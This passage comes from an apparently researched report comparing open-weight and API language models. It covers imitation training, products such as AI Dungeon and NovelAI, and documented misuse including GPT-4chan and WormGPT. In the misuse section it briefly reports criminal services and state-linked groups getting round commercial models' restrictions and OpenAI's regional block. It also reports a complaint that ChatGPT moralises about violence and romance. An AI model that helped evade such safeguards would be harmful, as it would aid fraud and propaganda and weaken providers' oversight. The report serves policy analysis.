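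About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on more conversations hardly raised the ratings. It also did not improve the models' scores for exam questions, factual recall or programming, and some scores fell.

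Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the imitation models learned ChatGPT's style and little else. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT, on a second attempt, 83%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the untuned LLaMA to 98% for the imitation model. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, the imitation model copied the structure of ChatGPT's reply, from the opening overview to the closing summary, but got the content completely wrong.

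The 70% figure also deserves some caution because it counts ties in the imitation model's favour and leaves out programming questions. The researchers removed those questions because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, but LLaMA would probably have looked much worse than ChatGPT on them. For a start-up selling short marketing texts, though, the raters' opinion is arguably more relevant than a score on exam questions, because customers who want a pleasant product description may care more about style than about facts.

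Copying a single skill worked better here too. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten real questions and answers from the NaturalQuestions benchmark and had it write 6,000 short factual ones in the same style. The table shows the percentage of benchmark questions each model then answered correctly without worked examples.

| Model | Before imitation | Trained on general conversations | Trained on benchmark-like questions |
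|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

The narrow training closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one. The 6,000 examples can hardly have contained many of the facts in the test, so they must mostly have taught LLaMA to produce facts it already had in the form the test expected. The form of the answers probably also explains the drop after general training, since a model trained to chat answers in full sentences, which the benchmark's strict marking can count as wrong.

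Gudibande and colleagues argue that open developers should therefore build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. Their clearest evidence for better base models concerns size, since the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did better than the 7-billion one after training on the same data. The improvement from GPT-2 to LLaMA was larger still, but LLaMA was both bigger and trained on far more and newer text. The researchers also note that they tried only simple ways of collecting data and never had ChatGPT grade the imitation model's own answers, which might have taught it more than copying ChatGPT's.

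Wang and colleagues disagree in part. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on a similar set of shared ChatGPT conversations, and its MMLU score rose from 42.3 to 49.3, whereas Gudibande and colleagues had found no improvement. The test conditions explain some of the difference. Gudibande and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, which gave the untuned model a pattern to follow. Wang and colleagues used none, which favored their tuned model because it had already been trained to answer questions.

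That can't be the whole explanation, because mathematics scores rose from 14.5 to 27.0 in a test where both models saw eight examples with full reasoning. ChatGPT tends to write out its working, and copying this apparently helped LLaMA make better use of the ability it already had. The same training lowered LLaMA's score on questions in other languages from 43.2 to 30.5. The effects of imitation therefore depended on what the copied answers contained, and "style" could include a useful habit such as working through a problem in steps.

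None of these experiments made open models as good as ChatGPT. The best 65-billion-parameter LLaMA that Wang and colleagues trained averaged 56.7 on their six tests, compared with 72.3 for ChatGPT and 86.9 for GPT-4. ChatGPT's developers may have trained it on some of the test questions, but experts also preferred ChatGPT's answers when they compared the two models on 332 requests.

### Chatbots on GPT-J

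The two 2023 papers suggest that the base model is decisive. Databricks, an American data company, had argued the opposite a few months earlier in *Hello Dolly* (Conover, Hayes and colleagues, 2023). The team fine-tuned GPT-J-6B, by then almost two years old, on Alpaca's 52,000 examples and called the result Dolly. They claimed that much of what impressed people about ChatGPT might come from the instruction data instead of a larger or better base model.

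The original Dolly took only 30 minutes to train on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, according to Databricks' model card on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Dolly Replication* reports that someone else repeated the work in six hours on a workstation with two GPUs.

Conover and colleagues supported their claim with five sample prompts. One asked for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe. GPT-J produced a muddled imitation of a discussion about Poe, while Dolly wrote a letter. Another asked for an advertisement for a used Nikon D750 camera. Dolly wrote a plausible one, but GPT-J produced rambling text about a possible scam.

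The samples show a real change in behaviour, but Dolly's answers have the weakness that Gudibande and colleagues later described. Its advertisement for the D750 camera lists nine autofocus points instead of 51, and its list of five science fiction books includes *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice. The comparison also makes the tuning look more effective than it was, because GPT-J was given no worked examples. Databricks chose the samples and was selling the platform on which customers could train such a model. The model card makes weaker claims than the announcement and states that Dolly is not a state-of-the-art generator.

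Nomic AI, a small American company, first built a chatbot on LLaMA, using answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, *GPT4All*). It then made a version based on GPT-J, whose permissive licence allowed businesses to use it. *GPT4All-J* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) reports that training this version cost $200, with about $5,000 spent on all the experiments and $800 on OpenAI's API across both versions. A compressed copy runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics card.

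They tested these models, their bases, Dolly and Alpaca on seven multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science. Averaging the seven scores gives this comparison:

| Base model | Before tuning | With Alpaca's data | With GPT4All's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 58.4 | 60.1 (Dolly) | 58.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | 61.0 | 62.5 (Alpaca) | 60.3 |

LLaMA leads by 2 to 3 points in every column, and tuning changes either model's score by less than 2 points. As in the four-base experiment, tuning left the better base's lead almost unchanged. The comparison is rough because the two GPT4All models had different data and training methods, and because LLaMA's result on one science test is suspiciously low, at 52.5% where Meta had reported about 73%. LLaMA's true lead is therefore probably larger.

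The seven tests only require the models to choose between given answers, and a lead of this size on them would not explain why Alpaca caused so much excitement when GPT-J had been available since June 2021. The better base clearly mattered on open-ended requests, where Wang and colleagues found that LLaMA won about twice as often as Pythia.

Dolly is still good evidence that people could have built a passable chatbot on open weights earlier than they did. GPT-J was already available, training took an afternoon on rented hardware, and from early 2022 OpenAI sold models that could write the instruction data. Generating a dataset like Self-Instruct's would have cost about $1,800 at summer 2022 prices, which were three times those of December. The main thing missing was the idea, and perhaps also the demand that ChatGPT created.

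Companies also faced a legal obstacle, because OpenAI's terms forbade customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, as noted on the pages for the Dolly replication and GPT4All-J. Databricks avoided the problem in April 2023 by training Dolly 2.0 on about 15,000 examples that people wrote from scratch. When Wang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples, it scored slightly higher on average than with Alpaca's data (30.5 compared with 29.0), though it did worse on open-ended requests. A company could therefore have used its own staff to produce usable data without copying anyone.

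### Reasoning models in 2025

Methods for improving base models have since changed a great deal. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained six smaller open models on about 800,000 answers from its reasoning model R1, most of them with long worked solutions. One of these models, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, solved 55.5% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same size as the GPT-2 model that Gudibande and colleagues used, solved 28.9%.

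Imitation clearly transferred more than style here. Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case, because a worked solution shows the student model how to reach an answer and a program can check the result. The base models were also very different, since Alibaba had trained these two Qwen models heavily on mathematical text before DeepSeek trained them further.

DeepSeek also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on the AIME with reinforcement learning alone, and the same base reached 72.6% when trained on R1's answers. A trailing developer with access to a stronger model's full reasoning could therefore get better results for less money by imitating it than by having its own model learn by trial and error.

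How much reinforcement learning achieves depends on what the base model already does. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes giving two 3-billion-parameter models, one from Qwen and one from Meta's Llama family, the same reinforcement learning on a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its work and go back when an approach failed, which Llama rarely did.

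Llama caught up once the researchers had first trained it on examples of such behaviour. This worked even when the examples ended in wrong answers, so Llama had lacked the habit more than the ability. Similarly, a small amount of the right data brought out something Dolly's base model could nearly do already.

Results from a single base model can be misleading. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen mathematics model at random. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Given the first 60% of a question from that test, the same Qwen model completed the rest word for word more than half the time, while a Llama model did so about 4% of the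 time. Qwen's original training data probably included the test, so some of the reported gains may have come from recall.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models solved more when given hundreds of attempts per problem. On this evidence, the training mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally, whereas imitating a stronger model extended the range of problems they could solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training lets a small model solve some kinds of problem that it had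 previously failed at every attempt. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's answers.

These findings mostly agree with the older ones that the base model matters, but they suggest that imitation is much more valuable. They are hard to apply to the period before LLaMA because Alibaba trained its general Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, about 45 times as many as were used to train GPT-J-6B. The nearest equivalent from 2022 is STaR, and GPT-J-6B was still weak at school mathematics after that training.

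## Products built on the API and on open weights

From 2020, companies sold the public products for drafting and conversation, two uses that benchmarks barely covered. These products show what customers would use and pay for, but not how often the models were right.

### Products on OpenAI's API

In March 2021, nine months after its launch, the API was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI. Tens of thousands of developers were using it, and more than 300 applications were live. One, from a start-up called Viable, turned customer surveys and help-desk tickets into short summaries. Another, from Fable Studio, wrote dialogue for a virtual character who could talk with people. Many of the developers had no background in AI or software engineering, and OpenAI provided tools that did part of the work for them. One tool searched a customer's documents and put the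 relevant passages in the prompt, so a company could build a support bot without training a model.

Jasper, an American company that sells software for writing marketing copy, was one of the biggest commercial successes. According to Contrary Research, its founders started exploring GPT-3 in October 2020, just after laying off half the staff of an earlier business. Three months later they launched the first version of Jasper, with templates for Facebook and Google ads. In 2021 it reached $42.5 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions.

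Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives the same figure in *Jasper* and expected it to pass $75 million in 2022. Jasper (2022) claimed in December that its recurring revenue had more than doubled, which would put it above $85 million, and that it had close to 100,000 paying customers. Sacra also estimates that Copy.ai, a rival that built five trial products on GPT-3 before one caught on, grew from $2 million to $10 million in 14 months.

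Even on Sacra's lower figure, Jasper's average customer paid about $750 a year. At Davinci's price before the September 2022 cut, $750 would have bought around 9 million words, far more than most marketers need. Customers were probably paying mainly for the templates and to avoid working out how to prompt GPT-3 themselves. According to The Decoder's *AI content platform Jasper raises $125 million*, Jasper also said it used a version of GPT-3 tailored to marketing.

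Jasper could build its product without having the model's weights, but its supplier, OpenAI, was free to compete with it. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which wrote marketing copy for free. Pardes's *The Best Little Unicorn in Texas* describes Jasper as winning until then.

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, came from a company with much better access to OpenAI's models, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor at the time. GitHub opened a preview of Copilot, built on a version of Codex, in June 2021, about six weeks before OpenAI offered Codex to outside developers. A year later it began charging individual programmers $10 a month. Copilot shows what a close partner of the leading developer could build months before any open model caught up with Codex.

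The products on record are mostly the successful ones. OpenAI chose the examples in its announcement, and start-ups that failed quietly left few records. Private use is also harder to see with open weights than with the API. A company that used GPT-J to sort its own documents had no reason to tell anyone, whereas one that used GPT-3 was counted in OpenAI's totals. Lists of known products therefore probably miss more of what people built on open models than of what they built on the API.

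### AI Dungeon on GPT-2 and GPT-3

AI Dungeon is the most useful case because the same game ran on open weights, then on OpenAI's API, and later on open weights again. The player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next.

Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in spring 2019. That version used a GPT-2 model with only 117 million parameters, and its stories were largely incoherent, according to 50 Years of Text Games' *2019*. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November, Walton fine-tuned it on stories from an interactive fiction website. He also replaced the menu of actions with a box where players could type anything.

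The new version, which used a model that anyone could download, went online in December 2019 and had 100,000 players within a week. Each session copied five gigabytes of model data between servers, which cost 30 to 40 cents. The bill reached $50,000 in three days, so Walton took the game offline. Within days, he and some players had set up a way to share the files directly so that people could run the model on their own computers. By February 2020, more than a million people had played.

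Walton and his brother founded the company Latitude to run the game commercially. Its engineers let players pin facts to be included in every request, and they extended the text sent to the model to cover the last eight exchanges. A separate model detected when a player had completed a quest. But the game still kept no record of where characters were or what they were carrying, apart from the text of the story. 50 Years of Text Games concludes that by far the biggest improvements came from better underlying models, which fits the experiments that compared base models.

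In July 2020 Latitude gave paying subscribers Dragon, a version of its game that ran on GPT-3. Latitude's *Dragon Model Upgrade* says the company had spent several weeks working with OpenAI to fine-tune the model on data from the game and test it with players. Walton wrote that the first version could "almost never form a cohesive story", while Dragon could keep a story coherent for hundreds of turns. He admitted that the example he gave might be slightly cherry-picked. An experienced player quoted in Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) called the improvement in storytelling "heavenly".

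OpenAI treated Latitude in ways that an ordinary start-up in 2020 could not have counted on. Latitude fine-tuned GPT-3 about a year before OpenAI opened fine-tuning to every API user. OpenAI also exempted it from the content filters that most customers had to use, and advertised its game as an example of what GPT-3 could do.

### The dispute over content

In early 2021 some players were using AI Dungeon to produce sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Wired that it had discovered this in April through its new monitoring system. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* says instead that Latitude noticed the problem in published stories and raised it with OpenAI.

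OpenAI changed its policy to prohibit such content, and Latitude says it agreed with the decision. But Latitude had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude says there was a real risk that OpenAI would shut it down.

Latitude started testing its own filter on April 26 without telling players. The filter flagged phrases as harmless as "8-year-old laptop", and the system banned some players by mistake. To comply with OpenAI's policy, Latitude also had people review players' stories, including private ones. Three weeks later, Utah Business found that the game's rating on Google Play had fallen to 2.6 out of 5, from a high of 4.8.

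The model produced some of the banned content without any prompting by the player, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written. Players found unsafe text in the data Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and the company removed that text and trained a new version. Latitude then concluded that OpenAI's base model had also learned from unsafe data, which only OpenAI could fix.

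With open weights, Latitude could have tried to train the problem out of the base model. That might not have been easy, since GPT-2 had also generated sexual themes unprompted when the game ran on it in 2019.

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes a compromise that OpenAI and Latitude reached in August 2021. Latitude kept its access to GPT-3, but when a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, one of Latitude's own models would write the reply instead. Those models were slower, but they let players continue their stories. Latitude also stopped the manual reviews that month.

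Using the API also meant that players' stories passed through OpenAI. In May 2021 someone posted roughly 100 excerpts from these stories on the forum 4chan. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor who was labelling data for one of OpenAI's suppliers. OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. Latitude was slow to tell players, partly because of legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve all its communications.

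That April, a security flaw in Latitude's game also made every story publicly accessible, and one player downloaded several hundred thousand of them. He told Wired that 31% of a sample of 188,000 stories contained words that suggested sexually explicit content. This measure is crude, but it indicates that OpenAI's standard filter would have interfered with much of what people used the game for.

### NovelAI and KoboldAI

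Within days of Latitude's announcement, more than 6,000 people had joined the Discord server of NovelAI, a new storytelling service that had not yet released an early test version. NovelAI promised encrypted stories and no restrictions on content. Its team had a working prototype two days after forming, according to CoreWeave, the cloud company that hosted the service.

CoreWeave reported that NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers after about three months. These figures come from an advertisement for CoreWeave's hosting, but they suggest a substantial business. By comparison, AI Dungeon had a little over 20,000 players a day that spring, most of whom may not have been paying.

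NovelAI adopted new open models quickly. It started with GPT-Neo, which was about a sixty-fifth the size of GPT-3. According to NovelAI's *Models*, the company released a version of GPT-J-6B in June 2021, the same month EleutherAI published the original. It moved to Meta's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model in January 2022 and added GPT-NeoX-20B in March, a month after that model's release.

NovelAI fine-tuned its models to write stories. It trained GPT-J on 300 million tokens for this, less than a thousandth of the number EleutherAI had used to train the original model. Subscribers could also train small add-ons called modules to steer the writing towards a particular subject or style. Authors were the largest group of users, ahead of people who played text adventures or wanted a companion to talk to.

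NovelAI charged a subscription and reserved the larger, slower GPT-NeoX-20B for Opus subscribers, according to the unofficial guide *Story Settings*. KoboldAI, which also attracted former AI Dungeon players, was free, open-source software that people ran on their own computers or on Google's cloud service. The KoboldAI community also tuned models. It made one, listed in PromptLayer's *fairseq-dense-13B-Janeway*, by training FairSeq's 13-billion-parameter model on more than 2,200 ebooks, mainly science fiction and fantasy. Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run such a model at home, and no company could read the stories or withdraw the model.

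No one seems to have systematically compared how users rated these services and GPT-3. The players who left were angry about filters and privacy, and may not have thought the open models wrote as well. Their departure does show that thousands of people would accept a much smaller model, and that over 10,000 would pay for one, in return for control over their stories. Jasper's customers had little reason to accept a smaller model for more control, because advertising copy rarely conflicted with OpenAI's rules.

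NovelAI, which had started on GPT-Neo, eventually trained its own base models. Kayra, released in July 2023, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.6 trillion tokens. By the 6ND estimate, this took 1.2 × 10²³ operations, enough to make Kayra a GPT-3-like model. NovelAI reached that level of compute three years after GPT-3, using newer hardware.

Although NovelAI could train base models from scratch, it chose to build Erato, released in September 2024, on a much larger open model, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The company says it used more compute to adapt Llama 3 than it had used for the original training of its own model, Kayra.

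### AI Dungeon after OpenAI

AI21 Labs, the developer of Jurassic-1, gave Latitude an alternative to OpenAI. It opened its API as a public beta in August 2021 and, in *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*, invited developers to build products on the 178-billion-parameter version. *AI Dungeon’s Synthetic Story and Pictures Released on Steam Gaming Platform* reports that the game switched to Jurassic-1 in early 2022.

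Latitude found that OpenAI's model cost too much and that its restrictions on violence made it hard to run a game about quests and sword fights, according to AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022). A text adventure uses far more tokens than the player sees, because each turn sends part of the earlier story back to the model. If a turn sent 1,000 tokens to Davinci at its list price, 100 turns would cost about $6. The price Latitude actually paid was not public, but a few keen players could clearly run up API charges equal to their monthly subscription fees, which Jasper's customers could not.

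AI21 first supplied Latitude with the full Jurassic-1, then with a cheaper and faster version that had 17 billion parameters. The savings let Latitude generate several replies at once and show the player only the best. AI21 claims that this brought the quality close to that of larger models, and that the 17-billion-parameter version wrote better than GPT-J or OpenAI's Curie. These claims come from AI21's advertising, but Latitude also ran GPT-J itself and still paid AI21 for a larger model.

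Free players got GPT-J under the name Griffin. Latitude's *What is Griffin?* warns that its replies might need more retries or editing. Subscribers got Dragon, which by 2023 ran on AI21's 17-billion-parameter Jurassic-2 Mid. Latitude's *What is Dragon?* says it recognised references that Griffin missed and was better at recalling important parts of the story. Latitude had a reason to praise Dragon because it was selling it, but its descriptions fit the benchmark results, in which GPT-J was weak at recalling facts.

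Latitude gained more freedom over content by moving to AI21, a second supplier with different rules. It still did not hold the weights of its main model, so it remained exposed to AI21's decisions. It later designed the game so that it no longer depended on a single provider.

The table shows the main models behind the game. Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates* gives the exact dates from August 2023.

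| Date | Model in AI Dungeon | How Latitude got it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | open weights |
| December 2019 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | open weights |
| July 2020 | GPT-3 (Dragon, for subscribers) | OpenAI's API |
| early 2022 | Jurassic-1, 178 billion and later 17 billion | AI21 |
| by 2022 | GPT-J, 6 billion (Griffin, free) | open weights |
| August 2023 | updated Jurassic-2 Mid, 17 billion (Dragon) | AI21 |
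| December 2023 | MythoMax, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 | open weights |
| December 2023 | Mixtral, 46.7 billion (for subscribers) | open weights |
| February 2024 | Tiefighter, another 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 | open weights |
| February 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (for the higher subscription tiers) | closed model from OpenAI |

GPT-J was still AI Dungeon's free model at the end of 2023, two and a half years after its release. Player comparisons are missing for the earlier period, but Latitude ran preference tests on GPT-J's successors. Players chose MythoMax's replies 50% more often than Griffin's, or about 60% of the time if they had to pick one of the two. Latitude's *Making MythoMax the main free model in AI Dungeon* reports that MythoMax, an open model available to free players, also beat Dragon, the closed model Latitude had been selling.

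Players favored MythoMax and Tiefighter over Griffin more strongly in their choice of model than in the tests. Six times as many were using one of those two as were using Griffin, even before Latitude made MythoMax the default for most free players.

Among the paid models, more than 75% of the players who answered a survey preferred Mixtral, from the French company Mistral AI. The alternatives included ChatGPT, which Latitude's *About our Premium AI Models* criticises for moralising about violence and romance. The respondents may not be typical players, but *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling* also ranks Mixtral first, with MythoMax close behind. Its reviewer played similar stories on both and on Dragon. Tiefighter, the other new free model, came from the KoboldAI community, which some players had joined after leaving AI Dungeon in 2021.

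## Recorded misuse of text generators

From 2020, researchers warned that language models would help propagandists, extremists and fraudsters. Yet there are few documented cases of serious harm from text generators between then and early 2023. One possible reason is that the open models were weak. Malicious users may also have had little interest in the technology, or may have used it undetected.

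### What researchers tested

In 2019 CTEC, an American research centre on terrorism and extremism, found that GPT-2 could produce convincing extremist manifestos after fine-tuning. According to CTEC's follow-up paper on GPT-3, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), fine-tuning GPT-2 took hours without top-end hardware. The researchers got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic programme.

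Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran broader tests for its May 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to GPT-3, and they tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 needed little help to write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. For messages meant to change people's minds, a person guided the model and picked the best results. After survey respondents read five such messages, the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled. But they answered just after reading, so the result is weak evidence of what a real campaign would achieve.

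CSET thought governments such as China's and Russia's could almost certainly find the computing power to train and run a model like GPT-3. Axios reported that Ben Buchanan, one of the researchers, thought open versions were likely to emerge. Vice reported that other people would find such a model hard to access and too expensive to run.

CSET also experimented with the openly available GPT-2. Its researcher Andrew Lohn said in Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) that a small dataset and half an hour of training were enough to make the model write like the New York Times. The later imitation experiments showed that a weak model can learn a style much more easily than knowledge, and the style may be all that a propagandist needs.

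*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the evidence a month before LLaMA's release. The team came from CSET, Stanford and OpenAI, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in how people judged API access. They expected that a state, a company or a wealthy individual could fine-tune the open models of the time for specific propaganda tasks. They doubted that API restrictions would keep propagandists out, because many political actors hire marketing firms, which have legitimate reasons to ask for access.

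In June 2022, the Russian technology company Yandex released YaLM-100B, an open model with 100 billion parameters that works mainly in Russian. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that training it took 1.8 × 10²³ operations, which would make it a GPT-3-like model. Russians could therefore use a large model even though OpenAI refused to serve Russia, but YaLM would have been less useful against English-speaking audiences.

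Two experiments tested generated text on people who did not expect it. In October 2019 a Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2 to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. In a follow-up survey, volunteers could not tell these comments from ones written by people. In a later experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by GPT-3 and half by students. Legislators answered GPT-3's emails slightly less often than the students' on some topics and equally often on others.

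Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when a model saves a propagandist money. Suppose that a person can write W posts an hour or review R of them, and that a fraction p of the model's posts are usable. The reviewer has to read 1/p posts on average to find a usable one, which takes 1/(pR) hours, while writing one takes 1/W hours. If running the model costs almost nothing, it saves money when

R ÷ W > 1 ÷ p

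If a fifth of a model's posts are usable, it saves labour only if a reviewer can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is easy when posts are the length of a tweet. If the reviewer can read 20 in that time, the model saves 75% of the labour, and a model with four-fifths of its posts usable saves about 94%. A poor model therefore provides most of the possible saving on short posts. Long articles take more time to check, and the models of the period struggled to stay coherent over long passages.

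### What OpenAI caught

OpenAI said in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) that it had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. It had mainly prepared for misleading political content and for malware written with Codex. It found more of other kinds of misuse than it had expected, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The AI Dungeon dispute was another such case.

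OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's outputs because earlier influence operations had relied on long misleading articles. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on policy violations. The company came to believe that short posts spreading or drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk. A weak model would be good enough to write such posts.

Hundreds of cases in almost two years is a modest number for a service with tens of thousands of developers. But OpenAI gave no breakdown by type and did not say how much the actors had achieved before it stopped them. It also reviewed applications before launch, which gave propagandists good reason to stay away. The figures therefore reflect people who were willing to risk misuse under OpenAI's supervision, and they are very little evidence about anyone who downloaded GPT-J.

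### GPT-4chan

The best-documented misuse of an open model in these years was a stunt by Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel. He fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. The training data contained more than 134.5 million posts from three and a half years, according to The Next Web. The project took roughly three months, according to The Gradient (2022), and Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on the same board as if they were people.

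Fortune (2022) reports that ten bots wrote 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods, about 10% of the board's posts in that time. That share is consistent with The Next Web's figure of around 150,000 posts on a normal day. Kilcher's project shows that one skilled person could fine-tune an open model, which Goldstein and colleagues thought might be beyond most individuals.

The board's users took a few days to work out what was happening. According to Vee's *Automated Trolling* (2022), they first had to rule out government agents, whom they constantly suspect of infiltrating the board. The Gradient attributes the discovery mainly to how often the bots posted and how many threads they appeared in. Bots that posted less might have gone undetected for much longer.

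A forum where people post anonymously and expect abuse is about the easiest place to pass off such a model as human. Kilcher pointed out that most websites require a login, which would have defeated his automated posting, and that even 4chan had blocked him. His experience supports CSET's earlier advice that defenders concentrate on the fake accounts that distribute propaganda, since it is hard to tell who wrote a text.

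Kilcher also published the trained model on Hugging Face, along with code for running it on a server but not the code for the bots. Hugging Face first restricted access and then removed the model, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times and posted copies elsewhere. Hugging Face could not recall those copies the way OpenAI could cut off a customer. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*.

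Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, argued that no ethics board would have approved an experiment on unwitting forum users. Later that June, Percy Liang, a leader of the HELM project, and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, which hundreds of researchers and developers signed. Kilcher replied that nobody had shown a concrete case of harm, or any harm that GPT-2 or the original GPT-J could not have caused. The Gradient answered that he had done most of the work for anyone who wanted a hate-speech bot but knew little about AI. That criticism is fair, but in making it The Gradient also conceded that the components had been available for a year.

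### WormGPT

WormGPT was a chatbot sold on criminal forums as a ChatGPT without restrictions. Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality* dates its first announcement to March 2023, the month after LLaMA's release. When a forum member asked whether it was built on LLaMA or Alpaca, the seller named GPT-J, according to the security company Cybersixgill. Rafael Morais, the Portuguese programmer behind the service, told Krebs on Security (2023) that it had used GPT-J since launch. He would not say where the models behind it came from, so the only evidence that it used GPT-J is the sellers' word.

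Cybersixgill lists prices from €100 a month to €5,000 for a private version. Morais said about 200 customers had paid. By comparison, the storytelling service NovelAI had more than 10,000 subscribers after about three months.

It is unclear how well WormGPT worked. Kelley (2023), in *WormGPT*, had it write a fraudulent email asking an employee to pay a fake invoice, and called the result remarkably persuasive. He was working with SlashNext, a company that sells protection against such emails. The first readers to comment on Krebs's article thought the email was full of warning signs. Cybersixgill found plenty of interest in WormGPT on two forums, but no user explicitly endorsing it. Morais said that WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored model, or from ChatGPT with prompts that get around its restrictions.

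If the sellers told the truth, GPT-J, released in June 2021, was still good enough to sell to criminals in mid-2023, when better open models existed. Yet Trend Micro dates the first chatbots marketed to criminals to around June 2023, and nobody seems to have advertised one in the 21 months between GPT-J's release and WormGPT's announcement. As with Dolly, the weights were already available, and the new factors were probably the example of ChatGPT and the supply of cheap instruction data.

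Many of WormGPT's rivals may not have had their own model. Trend Micro suspected that some passed requests to ChatGPT with a prompt to get around its rules. Sophos, a British security company, found users on four criminal forums and marketplaces calling such products scams. It also found a lot of scepticism about language models in general, including complaints that they were overrated and unsuitable for writing malware.

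### What malicious users choose now

By 2025 anyone could download open models far stronger than the original GPT-3, so malicious users' choices then show how much they value having the weights. Many still used closed models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, most of which added AI to existing methods to work faster.

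Some users combined several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to plan phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek's model. The article does not specify whether they meant to download the weights or use DeepSeek's own service.

The clearest case of misuse involving open-weight models comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same person later used ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned of those models only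 because the person used ChatGPT to edit the reports.

Yet in June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two other groups, probably Chinese, that got around OpenAI's block on China to write posts and make images with ChatGPT. The company could not tell why they had not used Chinese models. Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no response.

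Criminal services show a similar preference. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, a toolkit advertised as a private, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it relied on commercial models whose restrictions its makers had bypassed. Sellers evidently think customers want a model that no company can monitor, but providing one is apparently harder than misusing a commercial model.

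None of these reports can show what share of misuse runs on open weights, because OpenAI and Google see mainly what happens on their own services. In a June 2025 report, OpenAI acknowledged that it is only one part of the AI world.

### Why so few cases are on record

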